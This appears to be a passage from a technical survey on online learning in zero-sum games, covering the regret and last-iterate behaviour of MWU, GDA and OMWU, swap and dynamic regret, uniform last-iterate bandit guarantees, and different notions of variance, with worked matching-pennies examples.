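In each cycle of matching pennies, the row player has two losing phases and two winning ones. When both players lean towards heads, the row player is losing and drifts towards tails. The row player is then winning, so the column player also drifts towards tails, and the row player starts to lose again.

GDA makes the bookkeeping exact. While the players are inside the box, aₜ₊₁² = aₜ² − 2ηaₜbₜ + η²bₜ². Summing over T rounds and rearranging gives the row player's total loss in excess of ½ per round:

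Σₜ 2aₜbₜ = (a₁² − a²_T₊₁)/η + η Σₜ bₜ².

The fraction depends only on where the row player starts and ends, because the winning and losing phases of the laps in between cancel. It is at most 1/(4η). The sum η Σₜ bₜ² is the loss from moving in finite steps, and is at most ηT/4. Regret also includes what the best fixed action would have saved, which is |Σₜ bₜ|. Since each round moves a by −ηbₜ, this equals |a₁ − a_T₊₁|/η, which is at most 1/η. With η = 1/√T, total regret is at most 1.5√T.

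In continuous time, finite steps no longer add regret, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that an FTRL learner's total regret stays below a constant whatever the opponent does. For MWU, that constant is ln d. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, show that the opponent's total payoff depends only on the learner's initial and final cumulative payoffs. Two opponents with the same average strategy therefore earn the same amount, regardless of the order of their moves.

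Discrete steps give the opponent an extra gain that is never negative. For MWU, this gain is Σₜ eₜ/η, where eₜ is the same term that raises the KL divergence. Each step therefore adds to both the learner's regret and its distance from equilibrium. A small η keeps both increases small over T rounds, which is enough for a regret bound, but convergence would require the distance to shrink.

### Constant steps, strategies at the edge and √T regret

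The standard regret bound gives no useful guarantee for a constant step size, because its ηT/8 term grows in proportion to T. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) nevertheless proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that GDA with any constant step has regret of order √T in two-action zero-sum games with a single, interior equilibrium. They also proved that unless play starts at the equilibrium, at least one player uses a pure strategy in all but finitely many rounds.

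Their GDA is the FTRL version with the squared-length penalty, which keeps a running total even after the probability has reached 0 or 1. In matching pennies with η = 1, if the row player starts at heads with certainty and the column player starts at ½, the updates give the following.

| Rounds played | Row's regret | Column's regret | Gap of the average pair | Gap of the last pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
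| 100 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.065 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 35 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 353 | 353.5 | 0.0007 | 1 |

In the first 10,000 rounds, the gap is ½ in 140 rounds and 1 in the rest. The average pair still approaches equilibrium at the usual 1/√T rate.

The outward movement keeps regret down. While both players play pure strategies, their running totals move in a straight line and the energy (Bailey and Piliouras's measure of distance in the space of running totals) stays constant. The energy rises only when a player switches sides, by a bounded amount each time. The further out the totals are, the longer they take to reach the next switch. In the run above, successive quarter-laps take 2, 3, 4 and 5 rounds, and so on, so k of them take about k²/2 rounds, and T rounds contain only about √(2T) switches. Regret grows by about ¼ per switch on average, so it is of order √T. Bailey and Piliouras also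 use matching pennies with a step size of 1 to show that this rate can't be improved in general.

GDA with a constant step has low regret here because the two learners are playing each other. Against an adversary, its regret can grow linearly.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) follows up with larger games, namely weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with n ≥ 3 actions. Both players start from the same strategy and use the same rule, so their strategies are identical in every round. Each player's expected payoff is therefore always zero, though both can still regret not having played something else. For almost every starting strategy, GDA with a large enough constant step has regret of order √T.

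This proof relies on the large step, which puts the players on a pure strategy after one update. They then move through the actions in a fixed order, staying longer on each as the energy grows. GDA with a huge step behaves almost like *fictitious play*, in which both players use follow-the-leader. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove the √T rate for fictitious play too, however the players break ties. In other games, tie-breaking can matter. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play has a √T rate in all zero-sum games, and Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 using an adversarial tie-breaking rule.

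The minimum step size needed depends on the starting strategy. For smaller constant steps, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that once the energy passes a certain level, play stays on the boundary from then on. It is not known whether the regret is still of order √T for these steps.

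## Do stronger regret guarantees close the gap?

MWU and GDA cycle in matching pennies while keeping regret of order √T, which is a weak guarantee by current standards. Some learners have regret that stays bounded as T grows, and others have low regret against richer comparators than a single fixed action. Each of these guarantees gives more information about the iterates than ordinary regret does, but none of them bounds the last iterate.

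### Regret that stops growing

When two OMWU learners with a small constant step size play a zero-sum game, their regrets add up to at most a constant, however long they play. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) traces such bounds to a class of learners that Syrgkanis and colleagues identified in 2015. The regrets stay bounded because the players' strategies move little in total, as a later section derives. By the average-iterate theorem, the gap of the average pair then shrinks like 1/T instead of MWU's 1/√T.

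Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2019 that OMWU's last pair also converges in games with a single equilibrium. But Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that convergence can take arbitrarily long, even when each player has only two actions.

| Row player's loss | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the row player's chance of playing top and q the column player's chance of playing left. In the only equilibrium, p = 1/(1+δ) and q = 1/(2+2δ). With δ = 0.01, these are about 0.990 and 0.495.

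The difficulty comes from the column player's incentives. Right earns the column player 1 more than left if the row player always plays bottom, but left earns only δ more than right if the row player always plays top. The column player can therefore learn to play right quickly, but can unlearn it only at a rate of δ per round.

With a small step size, OMWU stays close to continuous-time play, in which the total KL divergence is constant, so we can estimate the whole first cycle by hand. These are the estimates for δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1.

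| Round | Chance of top | Chance of left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| about 130 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| about 2,600 | almost exactly 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| about 5,100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Play has three phases.

1. Up to round 130, right earns more, so the column player moves to the right. The row player responds by moving to the top.
2. From round 130 to round 2,600, left earns more, but by at most 0.01 per round, so the column player takes about 2,500 rounds to return to an even mixture. The gap stays below 0.01 throughout, and the players seem to have finished learning. Meanwhile top keeps beating bottom, and its lead in the row player's running total of losses grows to nearly 700.
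3. After round 2,600, bottom is the better reply, but the row player needs another 2,500 rounds to work off that lead. Until then the row player keeps playing top and the column player keeps drifting left. By the end the row player is paying about 0.51 per round and could be paying 0.08.

The cycle then repeats on a smaller scale, and the players do eventually reach equilibrium.

In the third phase, a row player who has been playing top would have done far better in each recent round by playing bottom. The player still has almost no regret, because top has the lower total loss.

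Cai and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently small δ there is a round, of order 1/δ or later, in which the gap is at least some constant that doesn't depend on δ. Their proof gives a constant below one in a million for OMWU, but the estimates above suggest that it is actually over 0.4. No bound on OMWU's last gap that depends only on the number of actions and the number of rounds can therefore go to zero, because after any number of rounds, the gap can still be at least this constant if δ is small enough. Copying each action n times extends the result to larger games.

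They also ran the game with η = 0.1 and three values of δ. The length of the flat stretch was inversely proportional to δ, as expected from the proof. The simulations needed 1,000 digits of precision because the row player's chance of bottom fell below e⁻⁵⁰, so double-precision arithmetic would have rounded the chance of top to 1.

### Forgetting old losses

Cai and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the running total. OMWU is an FTRL learner, so 2,500 rounds of evidence for top still count in full after the column player has changed its play. They prove the same result for optimistic FTRL with several other penalties, including the squared length.

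OGDA also has a squared-length penalty, but it stores only its current point, so an OGDA row player starts moving back as soon as the column player passes the even mixture. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, p returns to its equilibrium value in about 30 rounds, when q has overshot by only about 0.01. OGDA converged quickly on this game in the simulations. Its last-iterate gap is at most of order 1/√T in every game of a given size.

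OMWU has the better regret bounds because they grow only logarithmically with the number of actions. Ranking the two learners by regret would therefore give the wrong order for last-iterate convergence.

Cai and colleagues connect their result to an older puzzle about solving large games such as poker. Regret matching, a simple learning rule, does much worse in practice than a variant called regret matching⁺, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Other researchers later found that regret matching corresponds to FTRL and regret matching⁺ to gradient descent. Cai and colleagues also conjecture that shrinking step sizes won't fix OMWU's slow last-iterate convergence. When they tested one such schedule, the cycles were smaller but took longer to complete.

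*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the flat stretch through the loss variance, the quantity that drives MWU outwards. When the only equilibrium is interior and the step size is small enough, OMWU's total KL divergence falls in every round by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the two players' combined loss variance. The divergence can therefore fall quickly only where that variance is large, and the players spend nearly all their time where it is small. In the second phase, the row player's loss variance is practically zero, since one action has almost all the probability. The column player's is at most about δ²/4, since the two columns differ by at most δ. As a result, the divergence falls by less than ηδ over the whole phase.

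### Best, random and last round

In a follow-up, Cai and colleagues asked whether OMWU at least gets close to equilibrium in some rounds. They distinguish *uniform* rates, which hold with the same constant for every game of a given size, from *universal* rates, which hold for every game but with a constant that may depend on the game. Here that constant depends on δ, now the smallest probability in an equilibrium that uses every action.

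| Iterate | OGDA, uniform | OMWU, uniform | OMWU, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | O(T^(−1/2)) | Ω(1) | O(C·exp(−T/C)), with C at least of order exp(1/δ) |
| Random | O(T^(−1/2)) | Ω(1/log T) | O(T^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2)) |
| Best | O(T^(−1/2)) | O(T^(−1/6)), two actions each | follows from the random-iterate rate |

O marks an upper bound on the gap and Ω a lower bound, both up to a constant factor. OGDA's best, random and last iterates all have the same rate, and before this work no learner was known to behave otherwise, but OMWU does. With two actions per player, its best iterate improves at a rate that doesn't depend on the game. Its last iterate has no such rate, and its random iterate has none that is a power of T.

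In the game above, the smallest gap so far is already 0.004 by round 130. But the gap exceeds 0.1 in about two-fifths of the first 5,100 rounds, so a randomly chosen round is often bad. The estimates give roughly the same share for smaller δ, which suggests that the factor of log T in the lower bound comes from the method of proof.

The best-iterate proof combines two bounds on the gap. OMWU soon reaches a round with a gap of order δ, which is a good bound when δ is tiny, and the universal bound T^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2) covers larger δ. The worst case is where the two bounds are equal, at δ = T^(−1/6), so the rate is T^(−1/6). After a million rounds this is 0.1, ignoring constants.

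Lazarsfeld and colleagues have since improved the two-action rate to T^(−1/2) times √(log T), and they conjecture that the same rate holds in larger games. They also found that the rate applies only to the gap. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which OMWU, started from even mixtures, stays at a distance of at least 1/3 from the equilibrium for all of those rounds. Distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, added over both players. The gap can be small even when the distance is large. At round 130 in the run above, the gap is 0.004 but the column player plays left with probability 0.07 instead of 0.495.

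### Swap regret

*Swap regret* compares a player's results with those of the best rule for replacing each action with a chosen alternative, whereas ordinary regret compares them with those of the best single fixed action. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same move and cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Every round is a tie, and no fixed move would have done better on average, so neither player has any ordinary regret. But each could have won every round by playing paper instead of rock, scissors instead of paper and rock instead of scissors, so their swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

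Swap regret can't be negative, because the swap rules it compares against include leaving every action as it is. So, as Anagnostides and colleagues point out, a bound on the sum of the players' swap regrets also bounds each player's swap regret. The same isn't true of ordinary regret, which can be negative.

If all players have sublinear swap regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a *correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution in which no player gains by changing their action, even when the change can depend on the action they were about to play. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024), in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, used this to prove a result about individual rounds of symmetric zero-sum games, in which the two players have the same actions and could trade places without changing the game. In almost all such games, if both players run the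 same low-swap-regret learner from the same starting strategy, their play is close to the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

In all but a measure-zero set of symmetric zero-sum games, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to draw independently from the same strategy y. Both players use the same strategy xₜ in round t, so they both play action i with probability xₜ[i]². The average of xₜ[i]² over the rounds must approach y[i]², while the average of xₜ[i] approaches y[i]. The variance of xₜ[i] over the rounds is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, so it goes to zero. This means xₜ can be far from y in only a vanishing share of rounds.

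Paes Leme and colleagues compared two learners on rock-paper-scissors, starting both players from the same strategy. With Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's low-swap-regret learner, each of the nine pairs of moves had a frequency of 0.111, as it would under independent uniform play. With MWU, each tie had a frequency of 0.120 and every other pair 0.105. This small excess of ties means that MWU's strategy was typically about 0.16 from uniform in Euclidean distance.

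The conclusion fails if any one of the conditions goes:

- If the learner has only low ordinary regret, as MWU does, it can circle even from a symmetric start.
- If the two players start from different strategies, the Blum–Mansour learner doesn't settle in rock-paper-scissors either.
- If the game isn't symmetric, low swap regret need not help at all. With two actions per player, swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret, so in matching pennies every low-regret learner already has low swap regret, including an MWU learner that circles.

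The variance argument explains the matching-pennies case. The joint frequencies there contain the product of the row player's and the column player's chances of heads. This product averages ¼ whenever the two chances average ½ and are uncorrelated over time, like the horizontal and vertical positions of a point moving around a circle. The product becomes a square only when both players use the same strategy, and the average of a square depends on how much the strategy varies.

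Even when all the conditions hold, the last round can be bad. Paes Leme and colleagues insert arbitrary rounds less and less often and have the learners ignore the results, as in the example with bad rounds at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

They also prove that a learner must take the order of events into account to guarantee low swap regret. If its play depends only on how often the opponent has used each action, as MWU's does, some opponent can give it swap regret proportional to T. Suppose a player with three actions scores 1 for matching the opponent, who plays action 1 for a third of the game, then action 2 for a third, then action 3. A learner that relies on these counts mostly stays on action 1 during the second third and on action 2 during the last, so it would have scored more by replacing every 2 with a 3. The same slowness hurts OMWU's last iterate.

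### Dynamic regret

The players' total dynamic regret is the sum of the gaps over all T rounds, so if it grows more slowly than T, the expected gap of a uniformly random round goes to zero as T grows.

Such a bound is harder to get than a bound on ordinary regret. Cai and colleagues proved their universal random-iterate rate for OMWU by combining two weaker facts.

1. Cut the T rounds into blocks of B rounds. Over any stretch of consecutive rounds, the two players' ordinary regrets add up to at most order 1/δ, whatever its length. The T/B blocks together contribute T/(Bδ).
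2. Within a block the best reply can change, because the losses drift. The total drift over T rounds is at most of order √T, since OMWU moves little. Keeping the first best reply for the whole block costs at most about B times the drift in that block, so all the blocks together cost B√T.
3. The choice B = T^(1/4)·δ^(−1/2) makes the two costs equal. Their sum is then of order T^(3/4)·δ^(−1/2), and dividing by T gives the rate in the table.

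The first fact doesn't hold for OMWU against an adversary. It depends on both players using OMWU.

An algorithm with dynamic regret of order √T can still play badly in the final rounds. Hait and colleagues point to algorithms that achieve this regret when players see only sampled payoffs and each other's actions. These algorithms give a t^(−1/2) random-iterate rate, but they belong to a family that fails in the last iterate even when there is no opponent.

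If total dynamic regret stayed below a constant C forever, the gaps would have a finite sum and so go to zero. At most C/ε rounds could have a gap above ε, but those rounds could come at any time, so the bound would prove last-iterate convergence without a rate. To get a rate, we would also need a reason why a late round can't be worse than the earlier ones.

### One learner and a guarantee for every round

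Researchers have defined guarantees that deal directly with bad rounds for a single learner choosing among options with unknown average payoffs. The shortfall in a round is the best option's average payoff minus the average payoff of the option the learner chose.

Dann and colleagues introduced the *uniform-PAC* guarantee in 2017 (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, and for every ε > 0 at once, the number of rounds with a shortfall above ε stays below a polynomial in 1/ε. An ordinary PAC guarantee fixes one ε in advance, so a learner could meet it and still have a shortfall of ε/2 forever. The uniform version forces the shortfall to zero. If the polynomial is of order 1/ε², it also gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

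A bound of 1/ε² on the number of rounds with a shortfall above ε doesn't determine when those rounds occur. Ignoring constants, it allows 100 rounds with a shortfall above 0.1. These may all occur in the first thousand rounds, or some may not occur until round ten million.

The *uniform last-iterate guarantee* of Liu and colleagues removes that freedom. It requires that, with high probability, the shortfall in every round t is at most F(t), where F is a power of 1/t times a power of log t. They prove that no F that shrinks faster than 1/√t works for every problem, and that a guarantee at this rate implies a near-optimal uniform-PAC guarantee. The reverse is false, because some optimistic bandit algorithms have the second guarantee but not the first.

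Here, "optimistic" refers to upper-confidence-bound methods, unlike in OMWU. These methods score each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the standard version the bonus contains log t, so it keeps growing for an option that the learner neglects, and the learner returns to that option infinitely often. These returns rule out any bound on the shortfall that shrinks with t.

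lil'UCB gives each option a bonus that depends only on how often the learner has tried it. It returns to bad options only finitely many times and has a near-optimal uniform-PAC guarantee. But Liu and colleagues show that, even with two options and no randomness in the payoffs, it can return to the bad option so late that its shortfall in some late rounds is at least of order t^(−1/4). At round 10,000 that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the best possible rate (again ignoring constants).

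Elimination algorithms do reach the best rate. They try all remaining options about equally often and drop an option for good once the data show, with high confidence, that it isn't the best. With K options, any option that survives until round t is worse than the best by at most √(K/t), up to logarithmic factors, so whichever one the learner picks meets this bound. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for small reinforcement-learning problems, but it has to consider every deterministic policy, and a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

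Dropping options for good has the drawback shown in the earlier example with two slot machines. A uniform last-iterate guarantee gives low regret with high probability but can't give sublinear expected regret at every horizon. Liu and colleagues add that optimistic methods typically have lower regret early on, and that elimination does better later.

The table lists the guarantees in the order they appear. In its first four rows, "the gap" refers to two learners in a zero-sum game.

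| Guarantee | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of regrets stays bounded | The average pair's gap shrinks like 1/T | Any single round. OMWU can have a gap above a fixed constant after order 1/δ rounds |
| Sublinear swap regret, in almost all symmetric games with identical learners and starts | All but a vanishing share of rounds are near equilibrium | The remaining rounds, which may include the last, and all asymmetric cases |
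| Sublinear dynamic regret | The mean gap goes to zero, so a random round is good in expectation | A vanishing share of bad rounds, at any time |
| Bounded dynamic regret | The gap goes to zero | How soon |
| Uniform-PAC, single learner | For every ε, only finitely many rounds have a shortfall above ε, with high probability | When those rounds occur |
| Uniform last-iterate guarantee, single learner | The shortfall in every round t is at most F(t), with high probability | The small chance of failure, which rules out sublinear expected regret at every horizon |

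## What does "low variance" mean, and what does it add?

The guarantees in the last section allow bad rounds late in the run. A natural extra requirement is that the players' strategies vary little. But papers on online learning use "variance" or "variation" for at least four quantities, and only one of them measures how far strategies are from their average, so "low regret and low variance" may not be enough to make the final strategy good.

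### Four quantities in one short run

As in the previous section, the distance between two strategy pairs is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of both players' actions. In matching pennies, this is the absolute difference in the row player's chance of heads plus the absolute difference in the column player's.

- *Dispersion*, written σ², is the mean squared distance of the T pairs from their own average.
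- *Movement* is the sum over rounds of the squared distance from one pair to the next. Papers often call it the second-order path length.
- *Loss variance* belongs to one player in one round. It is the variance of the loss of an action drawn from the player's current mixed strategy.
- *Feedback noise* is randomness in what a player observes, from sampled actions or random payoffs.

Here is a run of four rounds that goes once around the equilibrium of matching pennies.

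| Round | Row: chance of heads | Column: chance of heads | Gap | Row's loss variance | Column's loss variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The average pair is the equilibrium, and every pair is at distance 0.1 from it, so the dispersion is 0.1² = 0.01. Each of the three steps changes both chances by 0.1, which is a distance of 0.2, so the movement is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. In round 2, the row player's loss is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The player chooses each half the time, so the loss variance is 0.1² = 0.01.

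The table doesn't show feedback noise because that noise doesn't depend on the strategies changing. In round 1 the coins match half the time, so a row player with bandit feedback sees a loss of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The variance of the observed loss is 0.25, and it would stay 0.25 if both players kept their round 1 strategies.

The quantities can also differ sharply. In the cycle from the second section, where the players repeat four pairs of pure strategies, the dispersion is 1 and each step adds 1 to the movement. But the loss variance is zero in every round, because a player with a pure strategy has only one action to draw. It is also zero at the equilibrium, where both actions have the same loss. The loss variance can therefore be zero both when the gap is as large as possible and when it is as small as possible.

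### Low regret and low dispersion together

Dispersion has the most direct connection to the gap. The average pair has a gap ε equal to the sum of the two regrets divided by T, by the average-iterate theorem.

1. If the row player moves a probability of 0.1 from some rows to others, the expected loss against any fixed column changes by at most 0.1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The column player's best payoff therefore also changes by at most 0.1. The same holds with the players exchanged, so the gap changes by no more than the distance the pair moves.
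2. Let dₜ be the distance of round t's pair from the average pair. The gap in round t is then at most ε + dₜ.
3. The dispersion σ² is the mean of the dₜ². If a share s of the rounds had dₜ above r, those rounds alone would push the mean above s·r². So s is at most σ²/r², which is Chebyshev's inequality.

Therefore, at most a fraction σ²/r² of the rounds can have a gap above ε + r. For example, with ε = 0.02, σ² = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, at most 1% of the rounds have a gap above 0.12. The mean of the dₜ is at most σ, so the mean gap over the run is at most ε + σ, which is 0.03 in this example. The players' total dynamic regret is then at most T(ε + σ).

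An uncoupled player can't compute the gap, but with full feedback they can compute their own regret and the dispersion of their strategies. If regret and dispersion are small for both players, the bound applies.

Neither low regret nor low dispersion is enough on its own. If both players always show heads, the dispersion is zero and the gap is 1 in every round. The row player's regret is T, because always showing tails would have given zero loss. If the players instead repeat the four-round run above forever, neither player's regret exceeds 0.1, but the dispersion stays at 0.01 and the gap at 0.1. Standard learners circle in a similar way, as the section on MWU and GDA showed.

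Even together, the two conditions only limit how many rounds are bad. In an earlier example, the players toss fair coins except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when both show heads. After 10,000 rounds, the average pair has a gap of 0.0014, and the dispersion is also about 0.0014. With r = 0.99, the bound allows 14 rounds with a gap above 0.9914, and there are 14, so the bound is nearly exact. The regret per round and the dispersion both go to zero as T grows, but bad rounds keep occurring.

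### Small steps can still go around in circles

Low movement is a weaker condition than low dispersion. The distance between two successive pairs is at most the sum of their distances from the average, so the movement per round is at most four times the dispersion. Movement gives no useful bound on dispersion, because a pair can travel far in small steps.

If the earlier GDA run of 16 laps in 10,000 rounds, with a step size of 0.01, starts from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 in matching pennies, its total movement is about 0.028, which is about what a single jump of 0.17 would produce. The dispersion is also about 0.028, so a typical pair is about 0.17 from the average. With T rounds and a step size of 1/√T, both numbers stay about the same however large T is.

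The pair can fail to converge even when the movement stays finite. Suppose the pair follows a circle of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium and travels 0.1·t^(−3/4) along it in round t. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, so the movement never exceeds 0.06. But the steps add up without limit, so the pair completes about 6 laps in the first 10,000 rounds and about 63 in the first hundred million. Both regrets are sublinear, but the gap never falls below 0.1.

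### Loss variance and the regret of OMWU

Loss variance drives MWU away from equilibrium and determines how fast OMWU approaches it. Its best-known use is in a regret bound for games with any number of players and any payoffs.

Chen and Peng (2020) proved in *Hedging in games* that OMWU gives each player in a two-player game regret of order T^(1/6), which beats the usual √T bound. Their main step was to show that an OMWU player's strategy can't change much while the player's loss vectors stay nearly the same. In a game, the opponent's strategy determines those loss vectors, so when one player's strategy changes little, the other's can't change much either.

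They also proved that MWU without optimism can't match this. For any large T and any step size, there is a two-action game in which at least one player has regret of order √T or more at some round between T and T + √T. For medium step sizes, the game is matching pennies. The outward drift takes one player so close to a pure strategy that they need about √T rounds to leave it, and one player keeps losing for a constant fraction of those rounds.

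Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, brought OMWU's regret down to a power of log T for any number of players. Their argument starts with a bound that holds against any opponent. Leaving out small corrections, it is

Regret(T) ≤ (log d)/η + (η/2)·Σₜ Var(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) − (η/2)·Σₜ Var(ℓₜ₋₁),

where Var is the variance when the action is drawn from xₜ. The first sum measures how wrong OMWU's guesses about the next loss vector were. The second sum has a minus sign, so a high loss variance lowers the bound.

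The remaining task is to show that the first sum is smaller than the second. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that if all players use OMWU with a small enough step size,

Σₜ Var(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) ≤ ½·Σₜ Var(ℓₜ₋₁) + O(log⁵ T).

Substituting this into the regret bound gives a regret of at most (log d)/η + η·O(log⁵ T). With m players and a step size of order 1/(m log⁴ T), each player's regret is of order m·log d·log⁴ T. Any constant below 1 would work in place of the factor ½.

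The proof of the inequality compares differences of different orders.

1. With a small step size, strategies change little from round to round, and so do loss vectors. The differences between successive loss vectors also change slowly, as do the differences between those differences. Each further order is smaller by a factor of about mη, apart from a correction that grows with the order. After about log T orders, almost nothing is left.
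2. The argument then works back down. For a sequence of numbers that wraps around at the end, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the sum of squared first differences is at most the geometric mean of two other sums, those of the squared numbers and of the squared second differences. So if the second differences are small compared with the first, the first are small compared with the numbers themselves. Daskalakis and colleagues repeat this step from the highest order to the lowest, and the errors from strategies that shift slightly each round end up in the log⁵ T term.

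The inequality requires losses to change smoothly from round to round. If the players repeat the four-round run from the table, the row player's losses violate it, because the variances of the changes add up to about 0.039 per lap and the variances of the losses themselves add up to 0.019. If the players instead take 628 rounds for a lap at the same distance, the first sum is only about a ten-thousandth of the second, so the inequality holds, but the gap is still at least 0.1 in every round.

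Low variance in the changes of the losses guarantees lower regret but not convergence. The theorem also covers games in which convergence to a Nash equilibrium is unlikely. Daskalakis and colleagues note that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Their theorem shows instead that the frequencies of joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound also holds in the zero-sum game that Cai and colleagues used to show that the last iterate of OMWU can be bad after arbitrarily many rounds.

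The improvement in regret also applies only to very long runs. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, log⁴ T falls below √T only after about 1.3 × 10¹³ rounds, and below T^(1/6) only after about 10⁵⁴.

The same variance term is now used to design algorithms as well as in proofs. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) seeks low regret for a learner who takes turns with the opponent, so that each strategy the learner plays faces two successive loss vectors. It derives its algorithm from a potential function, a running score that bounds the regret. Subtracting a multiple of the loss variance from this score cancels a term that would otherwise raise it.

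### Noisy estimates and the "low-regret-low-variance" property

The phrase "low-regret-low-variance" does have an established technical meaning, and it concerns feedback noise. Hait and colleagues use it for a property of certain bandit learners. One such learner faces d actions with unknown average losses and works in epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch it estimates every action's average loss from the previous epoch's results. It then plays the mixed strategy x that minimises

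(estimated loss of x) + γ·Σᵢ ln(1/x[i])

until the epoch ends. The second term grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so the learner never gives up an action completely. Two facts follow from this choice of x.

- The estimated shortfall of x, compared with the action that looks best, is at most dγ.
- For every action i, 1/x[i] is at most d + (estimated shortfall of i)/γ.

The second fact limits the variance. In an epoch of n rounds the learner tries action i about n·x[i] times, so the variance of its next estimate for that action is roughly proportional to 1/(n·x[i]). The estimates are therefore more precise for actions that look good, because the learner tries them more often.

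For example, let γ = 0.01 and let two actions have estimated losses of 0.2 and 0.7. By the second fact, the worse action must have a probability of at least 1/52, or about 0.0192, and the minimiser gives it about 0.0196. The learner therefore tries it about 20 times in 1,000 rounds. The estimated shortfall of x is 0.0098, which is under the limit of 0.02.

Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, imposed both conditions as constraints on a learner that sees some information, such as a patient's symptoms, before each choice. They called the first the exploitation part of the algorithm and the second the exploration part. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, showed that a one-line rule meets both constraints without solving for them. The rule gives every action except the best-looking one probability 1/(d + shortfall/γ), which is 1/52 in the example, and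 gives the best-looking action the rest.

For a single learner, the two facts together bound the shortfall in the last round. They imply that each action's true shortfall is at most twice its estimated shortfall plus a term of order dγ. If γ shrinks at the right rate, the learner's shortfall in every round t is of order √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors. This works because "low regret" here refers to the current strategy, while ordinary regret is a total over the run.

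The proof fails in games. A single learner's shortfall is the average of the shortfalls of the actions it might draw, so accurate bounds for the pure actions give an accurate bound for the mixture. The duality gap doesn't average in this way. In matching pennies, each of the four pairs of pure strategies has a gap of 1, but the gap is 0 when both players flip fair coins. Hait and colleagues show that a version of the property holds for their algorithm in games, but they needed a different argument to bound its last iterate. A later section discusses the effect of noise in games.

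### When high variance helps

Low variance isn't always the goal. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) studies prediction with expert advice. In each round, K experts each announce a number, and the learner predicts a weighted average of them. The learner then incurs a loss that curves upwards, such as the squared error. The paper uses "variance" for a fifth quantity, V, which is the sum over rounds of the squared difference between the learner's prediction and that of the best expert in hindsight.

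For squared error, with predictions and outcomes between −1 and 1, they give an algorithm with

Regret(T) ≤ 32 ln K − V/2.

With 10 experts the first term is about 74. If V exceeds about 147, the learner has done better than the best expert. If the learner hasn't, V is at most about 147, so its predictions have stayed close to the best expert's in nearly all rounds of a long run. In general, either the regret is negative or both the regret and the variance are of order log K.

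The bound comes from two steps. Write ŷ for the learner's prediction, y\* for the best expert's and y for the outcome. Then

(ŷ − y)² − (y\* − y)² = 2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − y\*) − (ŷ − y\*)².

Summed over the rounds, the left side is the regret and the last term is −V. The algorithm, a simplified version of the existing algorithm Squint, keeps the sum of the remaining terms below 32 ln K + V/2, so the regret is below 32 ln K − V/2.

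Disagreement between experts can make a learner's regret negative. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the outcome alternates between 0 and 1. Each expert has an average loss of ½, but a learner that always predicts ½ has a loss of ¼ in every round. Its regret is therefore −T/4, and V is T/4.

The exponentially weighted average, the standard method for this problem, weights the experts as MWU does and doesn't satisfy such a bound. Van der Hoeven and colleagues construct outcomes for the same two experts on which V is at least T/2 but the method's regret is between −12 ln T and 2 ln 2. The method can disagree with the best expert in a large share of the rounds and gain almost nothing by doing so.

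They put the negative term to work in several ways:

- In online-to-batch conversion, the learner can stop reading examples once V is large enough, because its average predictor is then, with high probability, at least as good as the best expert.
- If someone corrupts the feedback by adding an error cₜ to the slope of each loss, the damage to the regret is of the order of the sum of the cₜ². The term −V/2 absorbs the rest.
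- A learner that must ask to see each loss can ask less often as its predictions move away from those of every expert, without a worse bound on its expected regret.

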